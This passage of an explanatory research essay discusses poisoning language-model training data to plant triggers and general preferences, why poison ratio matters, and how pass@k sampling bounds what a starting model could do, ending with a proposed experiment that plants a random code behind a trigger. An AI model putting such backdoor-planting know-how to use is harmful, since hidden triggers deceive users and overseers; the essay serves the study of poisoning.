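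Unlike the triggers of Souly and colleagues, phantom transfer depended on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, both 40% poisoned. A commenter on the post offers a convincing explanation. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does not weaken the response to that trigger. But a general preference affects answers of all kinds, so every clean example weakens it. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough may therefore apply only to behaviour that ordinary training does not weaken. This is consistent with the results for false facts, which were weakest where they conflicted most with what the model had already learned.

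### What zero successes can show

All these experiments need some way to establish that the starting model lacked the behaviour. A common one is repeated sampling. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, which is its pass@100. Researchers often compare pass@k before and after training to separate two effects. If training only makes a model choose its better answers more reliably, the original model should catch up as k grows. If the trained model stays ahead at very large k, it may have learned to solve problems that the original could not.

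In *Finetuning with Sampling* (October 2026), Karan, Chen and Du reported a gap of this second kind. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on correct solutions to 1,800 chemistry problems, such as balancing equations, and tested it on 600 others. The trained model kept its advantage over the original even at the largest number of attempts. On some problems that the original never solved, the trained model's success rate was as high as 67.2%. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not an attack, but it bears on whether training can give a model something new.

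It doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of solving those problems. A run of failures only puts a limit on p. The 95% upper bound is the value at which k failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Increase in log-odds from that bound to 67.2% |
|---|---|---|
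| 64 | 4.6% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8.8 |

Karan and colleagues also mention a success rate of 53.1%. Both this figure and the 67.2% would fit 64 attempts per problem, with 34 and 43 successes, though they fit multiples of 64 equally well. At 64 attempts, a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time would show no successes more than half the time. Raising its success rate to 67.2% takes an increase of 5.3 in log-odds, about the same as the average increase in the Infusion image attacks. So a jump from zero to 67.2% can come entirely from reweighting. The 67.2% is also the largest figure among many problems, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. The persistent gap between the two curves across the whole test is better evidence that the model learned something.

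Some of the chemistry problems were multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer within 64 attempts. If the original model never chose that answer, it was confidently wrong, and training may have corrected its preference without teaching it much chemistry. An occasional correct answer on such a question is also weak evidence of skill, because it could be a lucky guess.

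Another part of the study supports the view that existing tendencies make learning easier. Before training, Karan and colleagues had the model rewrite each expert solution repeatedly, keeping versions to which it assigned a higher probability. About 94% of the rewritten solutions were still correct. A Qwen model that started with an accuracy of 34.3% reached 66.0% after training on its own rewrites, compared with 61.8% after training on the original expert solutions and 57.3% after training on solutions rewritten for Olmo. The problems were the same each time, so the main difference was how closely the wording and reasoning matched what the model would have written.

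The attack experiments have the same sampling limits. Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 questions to measure its preference, so a model that never expressed the preference in its 50 answers could still express it up to 5.8% of the time.

A researcher can still guarantee that a behaviour was absent by choosing it at random after fixing the starting model. Suppose the researcher draws a random 20-digit code, then poisons the training data so that a trigger produces it. The starting model's probabilities for all possible codes can't add up to more than one, so its average probability for a randomly drawn code is at most 10⁻²⁰. Establishing this requires no sampling, and no prompt could elicit the code without supplying it. If the poisoned model gives the code in response to the trigger, the attack has added a sequence that the starting model didn't have, although that model could already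 produce the individual digits. The researcher could then vary the code's length and compare it with familiar phrases of equal length to measure how many more poisoned documents the unfamiliar content requires.
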